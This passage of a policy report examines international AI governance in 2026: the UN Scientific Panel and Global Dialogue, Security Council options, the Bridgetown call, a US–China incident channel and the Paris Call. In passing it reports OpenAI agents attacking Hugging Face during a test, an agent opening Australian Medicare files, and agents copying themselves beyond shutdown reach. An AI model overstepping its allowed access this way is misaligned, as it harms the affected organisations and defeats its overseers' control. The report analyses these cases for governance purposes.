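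The Panel warned that interactions between AI agents could lead to "miscoordination, conflict and collusion". Ten days after publication, OpenAI's agents began their joint attack on Hugging Face. The Panel had taken the warning from earlier research, which OpenAI could also have read, and it had no way to make the company change its test.

The Panel noted that "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share", and its own access is no better. Its September brief on the Hugging Face attack could therefore only be as good as the accounts that OpenAI, METR and others had chosen to publish.

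Resolution 79/325 also bars the Panel from military matters. The Panel's members concluded that they could not examine military chemical and biological risks, so a secret state weapons programme is outside their remit. Nor can the Security Council ask the Panel whether interacting algorithms might start a war, a danger that a European diplomat raised before the September meeting. The Council working group that Zeng Yi proposed in 2023 could have studied that question.

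The Panel may inform policy but not prescribe it. It came close to prescribing policy when it called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. The UN's digital office runs the Panel's secretariat, so a sceptical government could reasonably discount that passage.

The co-chairs were blunter in public than the 40 members were in their joint report. Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high (United Nations, 2026). The report contains no such overall judgement. According to Mila, Bengio's research institute, the members are due to publish their first full assessment in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May.

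### The Global Dialogue

Governments and others meet at the Dialogue once a year to discuss AI governance and share what they have learned. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that national leaders, officials, campaigners and academics attended the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The heads of UNESCO and the telecommunications agency joined Guterres for the opening, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a machine transcript. Guterres told the audience that an experiment was under way on their societies "without a plan and without consent".

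He later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. This can't be literally true, since every UN member could speak when the General Assembly adopted its AI resolutions. He may have meant specialised talks on governance, in which case the Dialogue reached many of the countries missing from the seven earlier initiatives.

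The session led to a co-chairs' summary and several initiatives that Guterres announced himself. Hickok and colleagues list a pledge on child safety, a network and a fund for building AI capacity, and a scheme for environmental transparency. Guterres also wanted AI companies to disclose their full environmental footprint and run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026). Campaigners may find these useful, but none limits what a frontier model can do or requires a developer to test one.

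Two days is also very short for a meeting of this size. If delegates talked for eight hours a day and every member state spoke, each would have five minutes, with no time left for scientists or companies. A forum like this can spread information and show where governments stand, but governments would need many more meetings to negotiate a text.

### How the Security Council could legislate

Any member of the Security Council can draft a resolution on AI. To make it binding, the Council would normally first determine that frontier AI, or some use of it, threatens international peace, which allows it to use its compulsory powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The drafters would then write that the Council "decides" that states shall do something, rather than "urges" them to do it. If at least nine members voted for the resolution and no permanent member vetoed it, it would bind every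 UN member. A permanent member that dislikes a text can abstain without blocking it.

AI could probably count as a threat to peace. In 2014 the Security Council applied that term to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which was not a military threat. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued in September that AI gives more people access to expertise they could use for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. By that reasoning, AI belongs on the Council's agenda.

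Getting the votes would be much harder. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change and security that 12 of the Security Council's 15 members supported. More than one country might veto an order to regulate AI developers. The United States and Russia want each state to decide such matters for itself, and even China is unlikely to let the Council decide how Chinese laboratories work.

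Since 2022, the General Assembly has met to debate every veto, normally within ten working days. A government that vetoed an AI resolution would face that debate, but this would be a minor inconvenience if the veto kept foreign inspectors out of its companies.

The Security Council has imposed binding rules on all states before. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered them to make the financing of terrorism a crime. In April 2004, it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, months after investigators exposed a network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. The resolution requires states to ban private groups from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials and technology needed to make them. No parliament had to ratify either measure, and resolution 1540 bound even countries that had never joined the treaties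 on these weapons.

Some governments resented the resolution. India, which was not on the Council, objected to 15 states making laws for everyone. Compliance has also been patchy. Nearly all states have reported on their laws at least once, but many still have gaps in those laws, and the committee that monitors the resolution cannot impose sanctions.

Resolution 1540 already applies to a terrorist who designs a virus with AI, because it covers biological weapons however someone makes them. It may also cover some AI models, because a footnote extends the required controls to technology on a country's own control lists that could help in designing such weapons. A government that put a frontier model on its list for this reason would arguably have a duty under the resolution to guard it.

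The Council could make this explicit, and the five permanent members might agree, since none of them wants terrorists to have biological weapons. But resolution 1540, passed in 2004, mostly required other countries to adopt controls that the five already had. A new resolution that required developers to test models and block dangerous answers would mainly burden American and Chinese companies. Without that requirement, a new resolution would add little to resolution 1540.

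### The call from Bridgetown

Guterres made his most specific proposal for frontier AI at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. He asked states to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

He and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, issued a weaker call at the end of the day, saying that member states should "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX. States could do that and still have no framework in November 2027.

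Berliner Zeitung and Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* describe what Guterres and his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, have in mind. The table compares this with what the two men have not specified.

| | Specified | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Shared principles and methods that countries adapt to their own systems | Whether any part would later become binding |
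| Testing | Independent checks of advanced models | Which models count, who tests them, and what happens if one fails |
| Incidents | Reporting of serious ones across borders | The definition, the deadline and who receives the reports |
| Oversight | Independent and credible | Who appoints and pays the overseers, and what they may see |
| Timing | One year | Who negotiates, and where |

A loose framework suits governments that want to keep their own laws, and it is easier to agree on than a treaty. But it is poorly suited to independent oversight, because overseers without a treaty or a national law behind them could see only what a company or its government allowed. The simplest solution would be for each country to give its own testers a legal right of access and share their results with other countries. American law does not give American testers that right, and the White House accord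 of September let each company choose its auditor.

The deadline is also ambitious. In 2023 Guterres asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Shortly before the summit, governments extended the Geneva talks on these weapons to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung. With his framework, Guterres is asking less of states than a treaty would require, so it could move faster, but no government has a legal duty to start.

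The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The aggregator Head Topics, in its preview *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend, but their attendance would not have committed either government to anything. Gill and Renata Dwan wrote in an article that neither country had backed some of the main earlier safety initiatives.

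Mottley made more specific proposals than the joint call did. She said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. She also wanted any AI system her government buys to come with a switch that lets the government turn it off. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the summit that AI was sometimes "moving faster than the speed of safety", though he also wanted it to spread faster in poorer countries. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, before selling in a market.

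Guterres took the proposal to the Security Council the next day, in a debate on resolving conflicts in an age of rapid technological change. He wanted states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility.

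He could also talk there about war, which the organisers had kept off the agenda in Bridgetown. He warned against connecting AI to the systems that control nuclear weapons, called again for talks on a binding agreement about autonomous weapons, and said that commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry were driving an uncontrolled race. In Xinhua's account, he did not ask the Council for a resolution on frontier AI.

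He also argued that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned people's trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". Most of that accountability came from national regulators. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies Boeing's aircraft in the United States, and no UN agency can revoke that certificate. His examples support strong national regulators working to common standards, which is close to his framework, more than they support a powerful new UN agency.

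### Would a nuclear agency for AI work?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Each state declares its nuclear material. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras, then compare what they find with the declaration. The agency assumes about eight kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, so it knows how large a discrepancy it must be able to detect. Its board can report a violation to the Security Council.

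This works because bomb material is scarce and physical. AI only partly meets that condition. Chips are physical, but a finished model is a file, and nobody knows how much computing power it takes to make a dangerous model.

The system also depended on an agreement between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made IAEA inspections compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose to inspectors. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect countries such as Zambia thoroughly but let the United States and China, the two countries that most need inspecting for frontier AI, decide which data centres to show.

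The International Atomic Energy Agency took a long time to build. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, it opened in 1957, and its standard agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material dates from the early 1970s. Even then, Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991. An AI agency could learn from that history, but AI changes much faster than nuclear technology.

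### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the closest model for the Scientific Panel the UN has created, which SpaceDaily describes as aiming to be for AI what the IPCC is for global warming. Since 1988 the IPCC has assessed published research so that governments can debate policy without first disputing the facts.

Much of the important evidence about frontier AI is held by a few companies. Bengio's panel can read what OpenAI publishes about an incident with an unreleased model, but no Brazilian or Kenyan laboratory can reproduce it. Climate research is easier to check because scientists publish most of their data, and a country that distrusts American measurements of carbon dioxide can take its own.

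Governments also approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line. This is slow and sometimes weakens the wording, but it makes the findings hard for governments to disown later. The AI panel's members control their own text, which helped them finish a report within about three months of their first meeting, but it also means that no government has accepted the report. The IPCC needs five to seven years for a full round of reports. If the AI panel took that long, most of the AI systems it described would no longer be in use by the time it finished.

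The IPCC also shows that agreement on facts can achieve little by itself. Its first report, in 1990, helped bring about the 1992 climate treaty. Yet the world now emits over 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990. The countries that would have to pay for cuts had reasons to delay them, and no scientific report could remove those reasons.

### Rules for aircraft

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards for aircraft, pilots and airports. It cannot ground an airline, but other countries can. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state has to recognise another's safety certificate for an aircraft only if the certificate meets the minimum standards. The United States goes further and stops airlines from adding American routes if their home country's regulator does not meet the standards. Most countries want their airlines to fly abroad, so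 they have a good reason to follow them.

Macron's proposal and Mottley's switch would use access to customers in the same way. This could partly work for AI, because OpenAI wants to sell in Europe and would probably accept some tests to do so. Barbados is too small a market to impose terms alone, but it could adopt a standard that dozens of countries share.

The method fails when a developer does not need permission to reach a country. The OpenAI agent that opened Australian government files did so without requesting entry to the Australian market, and anyone can copy an open model from a website. ICAO also needs about two years to adopt a new standard, which is acceptable for aircraft that fly for decades but too slow for rules about a particular AI model. An AI standard would therefore have to describe the required result, such as containment that skilled testers cannot break, and let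 engineers decide how to achieve it.

Aviation's accident rules may be the most useful ones to copy for AI. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries that designed and built the aircraft can send representatives, who may bring experts from the manufacturer. Investigators try to prevent future accidents and leave blame to the courts. They should publish a final report within a year if possible.

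In the Medicare case, such a rule would have put Australia in charge of the investigation, with American officials and OpenAI's engineers taking part, so Australia would not have had to rely on OpenAI's own account. Governments could agree on this without creating a global regulator or slowing the development of new models, and the United States already accepts the same arrangement for aircraft. Governments would still have to require companies to preserve and share their agents' records, because there would be no physical wreckage to examine.

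### Money, people and access

The Scientific Panel depends partly on donations. Its secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, for support that the members needed to do their work. This dependence is a problem even if the donors have no influence on the findings, because the Panel may have to meet less often if two of them stop contributing.

The wider UN is short of money too, partly because of the Trump administration's funding cuts. Its regular budget for 2026 is roughly $3.5 billion, which covers everything from interpreters to human rights investigators. Anthropic raised more than 20 times as much in its share sale in November. The UN cannot outbid AI companies for engineers, so it has to borrow experts from universities and governments. The Panel's members held more than 60 online meetings in three months alongside their other work.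 Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting.

Experts borrowed from other institutions can write a good assessment, but testing a frontier model takes a permanent team, secure computers and access to the model before release. Britain's AI Security Institute has all three. No UN body is known to have an agreement with a developer for such access. For now, the UN could help national testers compare their methods, but it could not test frontier models itself.

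Many countries could not act on a warning from the UN. Rich countries have about 500 teams that respond to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six in total, according to figures from Gill that Mediafax reported. The World Bank counts about 25 low-income countries, so most of them have no team. A shared reporting system would help these countries only if someone also paid for people to read the reports and repair affected computers.

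### The next Secretary-General

Guterres's framework has a year to take shape, starting on 23 November, but he leaves office 38 days later, on 31 December 2026. He said he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI.

As of 4 December, nobody knew who the next secretary-general would be. The Security Council has to recommend a candidate to the General Assembly, which requires at least nine Council votes and no veto. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reported that the Council's tenth informal poll, on 30 November, failed to produce a candidate. The table shows the four leading candidates, with figures from Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*.

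| Candidate | In favour | Permanent members against | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 2 | Heads the UN trade and development agency, which published a report on inclusive AI in 2025 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 1 | Her country develops its own open models, called Falcon |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 2 | Her country warned the Council about "digital colonialism" in 2025 |
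| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 3 | Heads the IAEA |

We can't infer much from these connections about what any of them would do with Guterres's framework. Grynspan's agency has drawn attention to the 118 countries missing from the main talks on AI governance, so she might emphasise including more countries. Grossi knows a great deal about what inspectors need, but more permanent members of the Security Council oppose him than oppose any other candidate. Each candidate has to avoid a veto from either the United States or China, which is a good reason not to promise much about regulating AI.

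Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, said Washington was looking for a Secretary-General who can resolve conflicts. He noted that the UN's budget had tripled and asked whether peace had tripled too. A Secretary-General chosen on those grounds might treat AI governance as a distraction.

Waltz also raised the possibility of a caretaker if the Council cannot agree by the end of the year. A caretaker could keep the Panel and the Dialogue running, since both rest on a General Assembly resolution and already have dates for 2027. But states do not have to negotiate Guterres's framework, and someone who might leave within months would struggle to persuade them to.

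## Agreements outside the United Nations

Several governments made agreements on AI outside the UN in the autumn of 2026. The United States and China agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. France won support from governments and companies for a declaration called the Paris Call. Britain wants the G20 to sign a compact in 2027.

### Why a smaller group might do better

A text is easier to agree on when fewer governments have to accept it. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a draft, whatever the others do. Two governments would both accept it about 90% of the time, and ten would all accept it about 60% of the time. All 193 UN members would accept it about once in 20,000 attempts. In practice, diplomats rewrite a draft until enough governments accept it, but this takes time and usually weakens the text.

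In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took 11 days to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, after years of failed talks. More than 100 other countries later joined. The General Assembly adopted a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, but it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and some of them, including the United States and China, have not.

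The 1963 treaty also shows that an agreement among a small group can leave out important countries. France and China took no part in the talks and refused to join. Both kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980, and the fallout spread beyond their borders.

For frontier AI, the most useful small group is the United States and China, because their governments have direct power over most of the leading companies. In June 2026, for example, an American order took two of Anthropic's models offline. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic obeyed the order although it thought it unwarranted. No UN body could have enforced such an order. But the dispute fuelled distrust in Europe, where people had no say in the decision.

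Countries without frontier developers might gain more influence by building AI together. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a blueprint, by Yoshua Bengio and several European research centres, for a group of states that would pool computers, data and talent. Such a group would depend less on American and Chinese companies, but it would also add a competitor to the AI race, which makes a disaster more likely in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

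### How Washington and Beijing came to talk

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House said this in a written statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

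Talks under Donald Trump took longer to arrange. After his state visit to China in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, as the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported. Both governments worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI.

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. American officials believe the United States is well ahead. This disagreement may make talks easier, because a government that thinks it is winning has less to fear from them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, said that Trump's confidence gave him more room to approve the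 discussions.

### One agreement, two texts

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, and each government then published its own account of the results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American account, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) quotes the Chinese one.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
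|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" | Keeps "AI" |

The two accounts differ only on the name. Beijing did not adopt the term "super intelligence" and, according to Reuters, said only that it valued Washington's use of it.

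The difference does no harm as long as both governments mean AI in general. But a later American administration could go back to using "SI" as researchers do, only for AI far beyond human ability. It could then claim that a channel for "SI incidents" had never covered ordinary AI agents, while China's text would still cover them. A sentence in both languages specifying which systems count would prevent this.

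Neither account includes a promise to limit what either country may build. Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### The Shenzhen meetings

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the talks for Washington. His Chinese counterpart is He Lifeng, a vice premier. In early November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The exchange would go beyond a hotline and give Chinese and American officials a rare chance to compare tests, because China does not belong to the international network of AI testing institutes.

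Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second day of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", he said, and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

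VOA reported that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. The leaders could have put it in writing. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same sentence in 1985, so it needed little negotiation, while a new sentence on AI would have needed more.

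China's account is vaguer than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is consistent with what Bessent described, but Xi could have said it without accepting any rule for his army.

Bessent's own wording also leaves unclear whether humans must take part in every military decision or only in major actions. Many warships have guns that can fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. Navies would have to switch that mode off if the rule covers every decision, but could keep it if the rule covers only major actions, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major action.

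A person can also be involved without deciding much. If an AI system suggests 1,000 targets in a day and one officer has eight hours to approve them, the officer gets about 29 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He thought the Chinese army wanted AI partly to decide faster than its opponents. The American military has similar plans. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

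The 2024 understanding covers only nuclear weapons, but it is more useful than the one Bessent described. Each side put it in writing, and the phrase "the decision to use nuclear weapons" is fairly clear. The agreement Bessent described is oral, and only one side has described it in detail, so it would be easy to deny later.

Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", without saying what they were. He also said both men wanted moderate safety regulations, but not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

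On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The meeting still went ahead, which suggests that both governments can keep incident talks separate from the dispute over chips. A pacing agreement would be much harder to separate from that dispute, because chips help determine how fast each side can develop AI.

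### What an incident channel needs

The channel is the most practical part of the US–China agreement, but much of it still has to be worked out. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting include no definition of an incident, list of contacts or opening date.

Stephen Wu, an investor, told the news agency AFP that an incident could mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. The definition has to apply before anyone knows whether an intruder is a person or an AI agent. The two governments could therefore define an incident by the systems it affects, such as power grids, hospitals, banks and military networks, and require a call whenever one side suspects that AI from the other country is involved.

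A hotline also needs someone at each end who will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. A hotline between ministers can fail in the same way whenever one government wants to show its anger. The United States and the Soviet Union had a better arrangement from 1988, with offices in both capitals staffed day and night. Their messages were routine, so answering one was not a political gesture. Bessent and He are senior enough to settle a crisis, but neither can be expected to read an AI agent's records in the middle of the night.

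Whoever answers the line in Washington also needs direct contact with the AI companies. In the Medicare case, Australia depended on OpenAI to warn it. If the files had been Chinese, American officials could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI had told them.

Bessent may have made that part harder. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack "you see" comes from Chinese models. If he meant that literally, he was wrong, because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July. An official who starts from that belief will be slow to suspect an American model.

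The hardest task is to show that an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other of this.

A hypothetical example shows why a country may need to back its assurances with action. China finds an American AI agent in a power company's computers and thinks the intrusion is equally likely to be an attack or an accident. A message from Washington calling it an accident should not change China's mind, because Washington would send that message in either case. China then asks the United States to shut the agent down within an hour. Suppose the United States would do so 90% of the time after an accident, but only 30% of the time if it had ordered an attack. If the agent is shut down in time,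 the chance that the intrusion was an attack falls from 50% to 25%.

The developer's records could lower that chance further. China would want proof that nobody had rewritten them after an incident, so each developer could send both governments a digital fingerprint of its agents' records every day. If an incident occurred, the developer would release the relevant record, and Chinese engineers could check it against the fingerprint they already had. A match would not prove that the record was complete. Releasing the record would also show Chinese engineers how an unreleased American model works, so Washington might prefer to leave some doubt.

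Advance notice would help too. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. A developer about to test the hacking skills of 1,200 agents could give similar notice to its government, which could pass it on to other governments.

A channel also creates a risk that each side will get used to forgiving accidents, which would let an attacker disguise an attack as one. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a hotline for cybercrime cases and promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Three years later, American officials accused China of breaking the promise, and the hotline offered no way to determine who was telling the truth.

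### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, for a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the French presidency described it as the first declaration to combine commitments from AI companies in support of a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models.

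The number of signatories varies with the date of the list. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society signatories, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but lists nine companies, without Sakana AI of Japan. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, so later counts may well be higher.

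The introductions to the two versions also differ by one word. In the Canadian version, the participants want rapid results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds verification, as does the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the text on the French president's website. Dario Amodei had asked the Security Council for verification in September, and it is the hardest item on the list to deliver.

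The signatories made three sets of promises:

1. They will build a common framework for testing frontier models, and publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and a public repository.
2. Developers will disclose known risks, support independent evaluation, and be able to shut their models down, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, also when it crosses a border.
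3. They will share warnings about serious incidents. Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

The promise about internal use would cover tests like the one that led to the July attack. But developers promised to shut down only operations "within their control". That excludes open models that people have already downloaded. It also excludes an agent that has copied itself to someone else's computer, which is when people would most want to be able to shut it down.

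Other promises have similar loopholes. Developers will support evaluation in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could give evaluators no more access than they have now. Signatories will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but the United States has few such standards for frontier AI. They will also explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents, but they do not commit to setting one up.

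CeSIA, a French research group on AI safety, complained that the call is too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). It sets no shared limits on risk, so if two companies found the same danger in their models, one could release its model while the other held back. The French presidency's announcement also gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

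The absences are a bigger weakness. The United States and China did not sign, though Bessent took part in the meeting. Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. OpenAI and Anthropic did, so the call has the support of two frontier developers. Some other signatories do different work, such as Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters.

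### Macron's condition for selling AI

Two weeks later, at the Bridgetown summit, Macron proposed making this voluntary declaration a condition of doing business, which the signatories had not promised to do. The change might bring in Google and Meta.

France could hardly do this alone, because it shares a single market with the rest of the European Union. Yet no official EU representative was on the list of participants in Paris, according to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*. The Union already has most of the legal tools. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover and require them to withdraw a model. The simplest way to carry out Macron's idea would be to add to the Act the promises in the Paris Call that it lacks.

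A company that refused would lose access to about 450 million people, so most companies would probably accept. The American government might not, since it already says that European rules drive its companies away, and it could respond with tariffs.

Macron also has to persuade Europeans that they can do without the models they exclude. On 3 December he urged Europe to invest faster in AI to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). A threat to exclude American models is more believable if European companies have good alternatives to sell.

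### Britain's plan for the G20

The United States and China belong to the G20, along with 17 other countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members produce most of the world's economic output. Andy Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, Libnanews reported. His "Manchester compact" would be ready for the leaders' summit that November, when the year António Guterres set for a framework ends.

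The G20 has no treaty and no permanent staff, and its leaders decide by consensus. A G20 compact on AI would therefore be a political promise, and either the United States or China could block it, much as they could in the Security Council. The United States did not attend the G20 summit in South Africa in November 2025.

The G20 has still achieved a good deal when its members are frightened. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, its leaders met in London and created the Financial Stability Board. The board coordinates standards for banks and reviews how countries apply them, while national regulators enforce them. A similar board for AI would fit the American view that each country should make its own laws. It could compare how national institutes test models and publish the gaps it finds.

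The G20's record on tax is less encouraging. In 2021 its leaders backed a minimum tax of 15% on large companies. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. He or any later president could do the same to an agreement on AI.

### Which summit promises were kept

Governments had already made many promises at a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. The more specific promises are easier to judge.

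At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Participants asked Bengio to lead a review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. He and his colleagues have published two full editions. Several companies also agreed to let governments test their models before release. They were slow at first, but in late 2024 the British and American institutes published results from joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These arrangements remain voluntary, so any company can withdraw.

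At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The leading American signatories did so, though xAI had only a draft, and several smaller companies missed the deadline.

The companies also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Nobody has been able to check this properly, because each company sets its own limits and can change them. Anthropic weakened this promise, the most important one, when it dropped its pledge in February 2026 to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its word on openness because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

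The Paris summit of February 2025, which is separate from the Paris Call, moved away from safety. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reported that China, France and India signed the summit's statement, while the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civilian uses of AI. Most of its aims are so general that it would be hard to prove a government had failed to meet them.

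More than 80 countries signed the declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, this time including the United States. Its safeguards are voluntary, and it is too early to judge most of them. The number of signatories more than doubled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, but the most specific promises from the summits came from 16 companies in Seoul.

### How the agreements compare

| | Members | Legal force | Means of checking |
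|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and channel | Two governments | Political agreement | None announced |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Two governments, in Bessent's account | Oral | None |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Voluntary | Evaluators whom companies admit; national authorities where they have powers |
| G20 compact (planned) | Up to 19 countries and two unions | Probably voluntary | Undecided |
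| AI summits | From 28 countries and the EU to more than 80 countries | Voluntary | Published company frameworks; tests that companies allow |

None of these agreements has inspectors who can enter a company against its will. The lack of inspectors may not matter much for a promise to share warnings, because a government will notice if it receives none after a known accident. But it matters a great deal for a promise about military AI, because foreigners cannot see how an army makes its decisions.

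The Paris Call contains the most detailed promises, but the two most important governments, the United States and China, did not sign it. They have their own channel, but Australia benefits from it only if one of them passes on what it hears. Testing could link the two groups, because the Paris signatories want to work through the network of national institutes, which includes the American institute even though its government is not a signatory. If American and Chinese officials exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects, the American institute could share with the network whatever the two governments allow.
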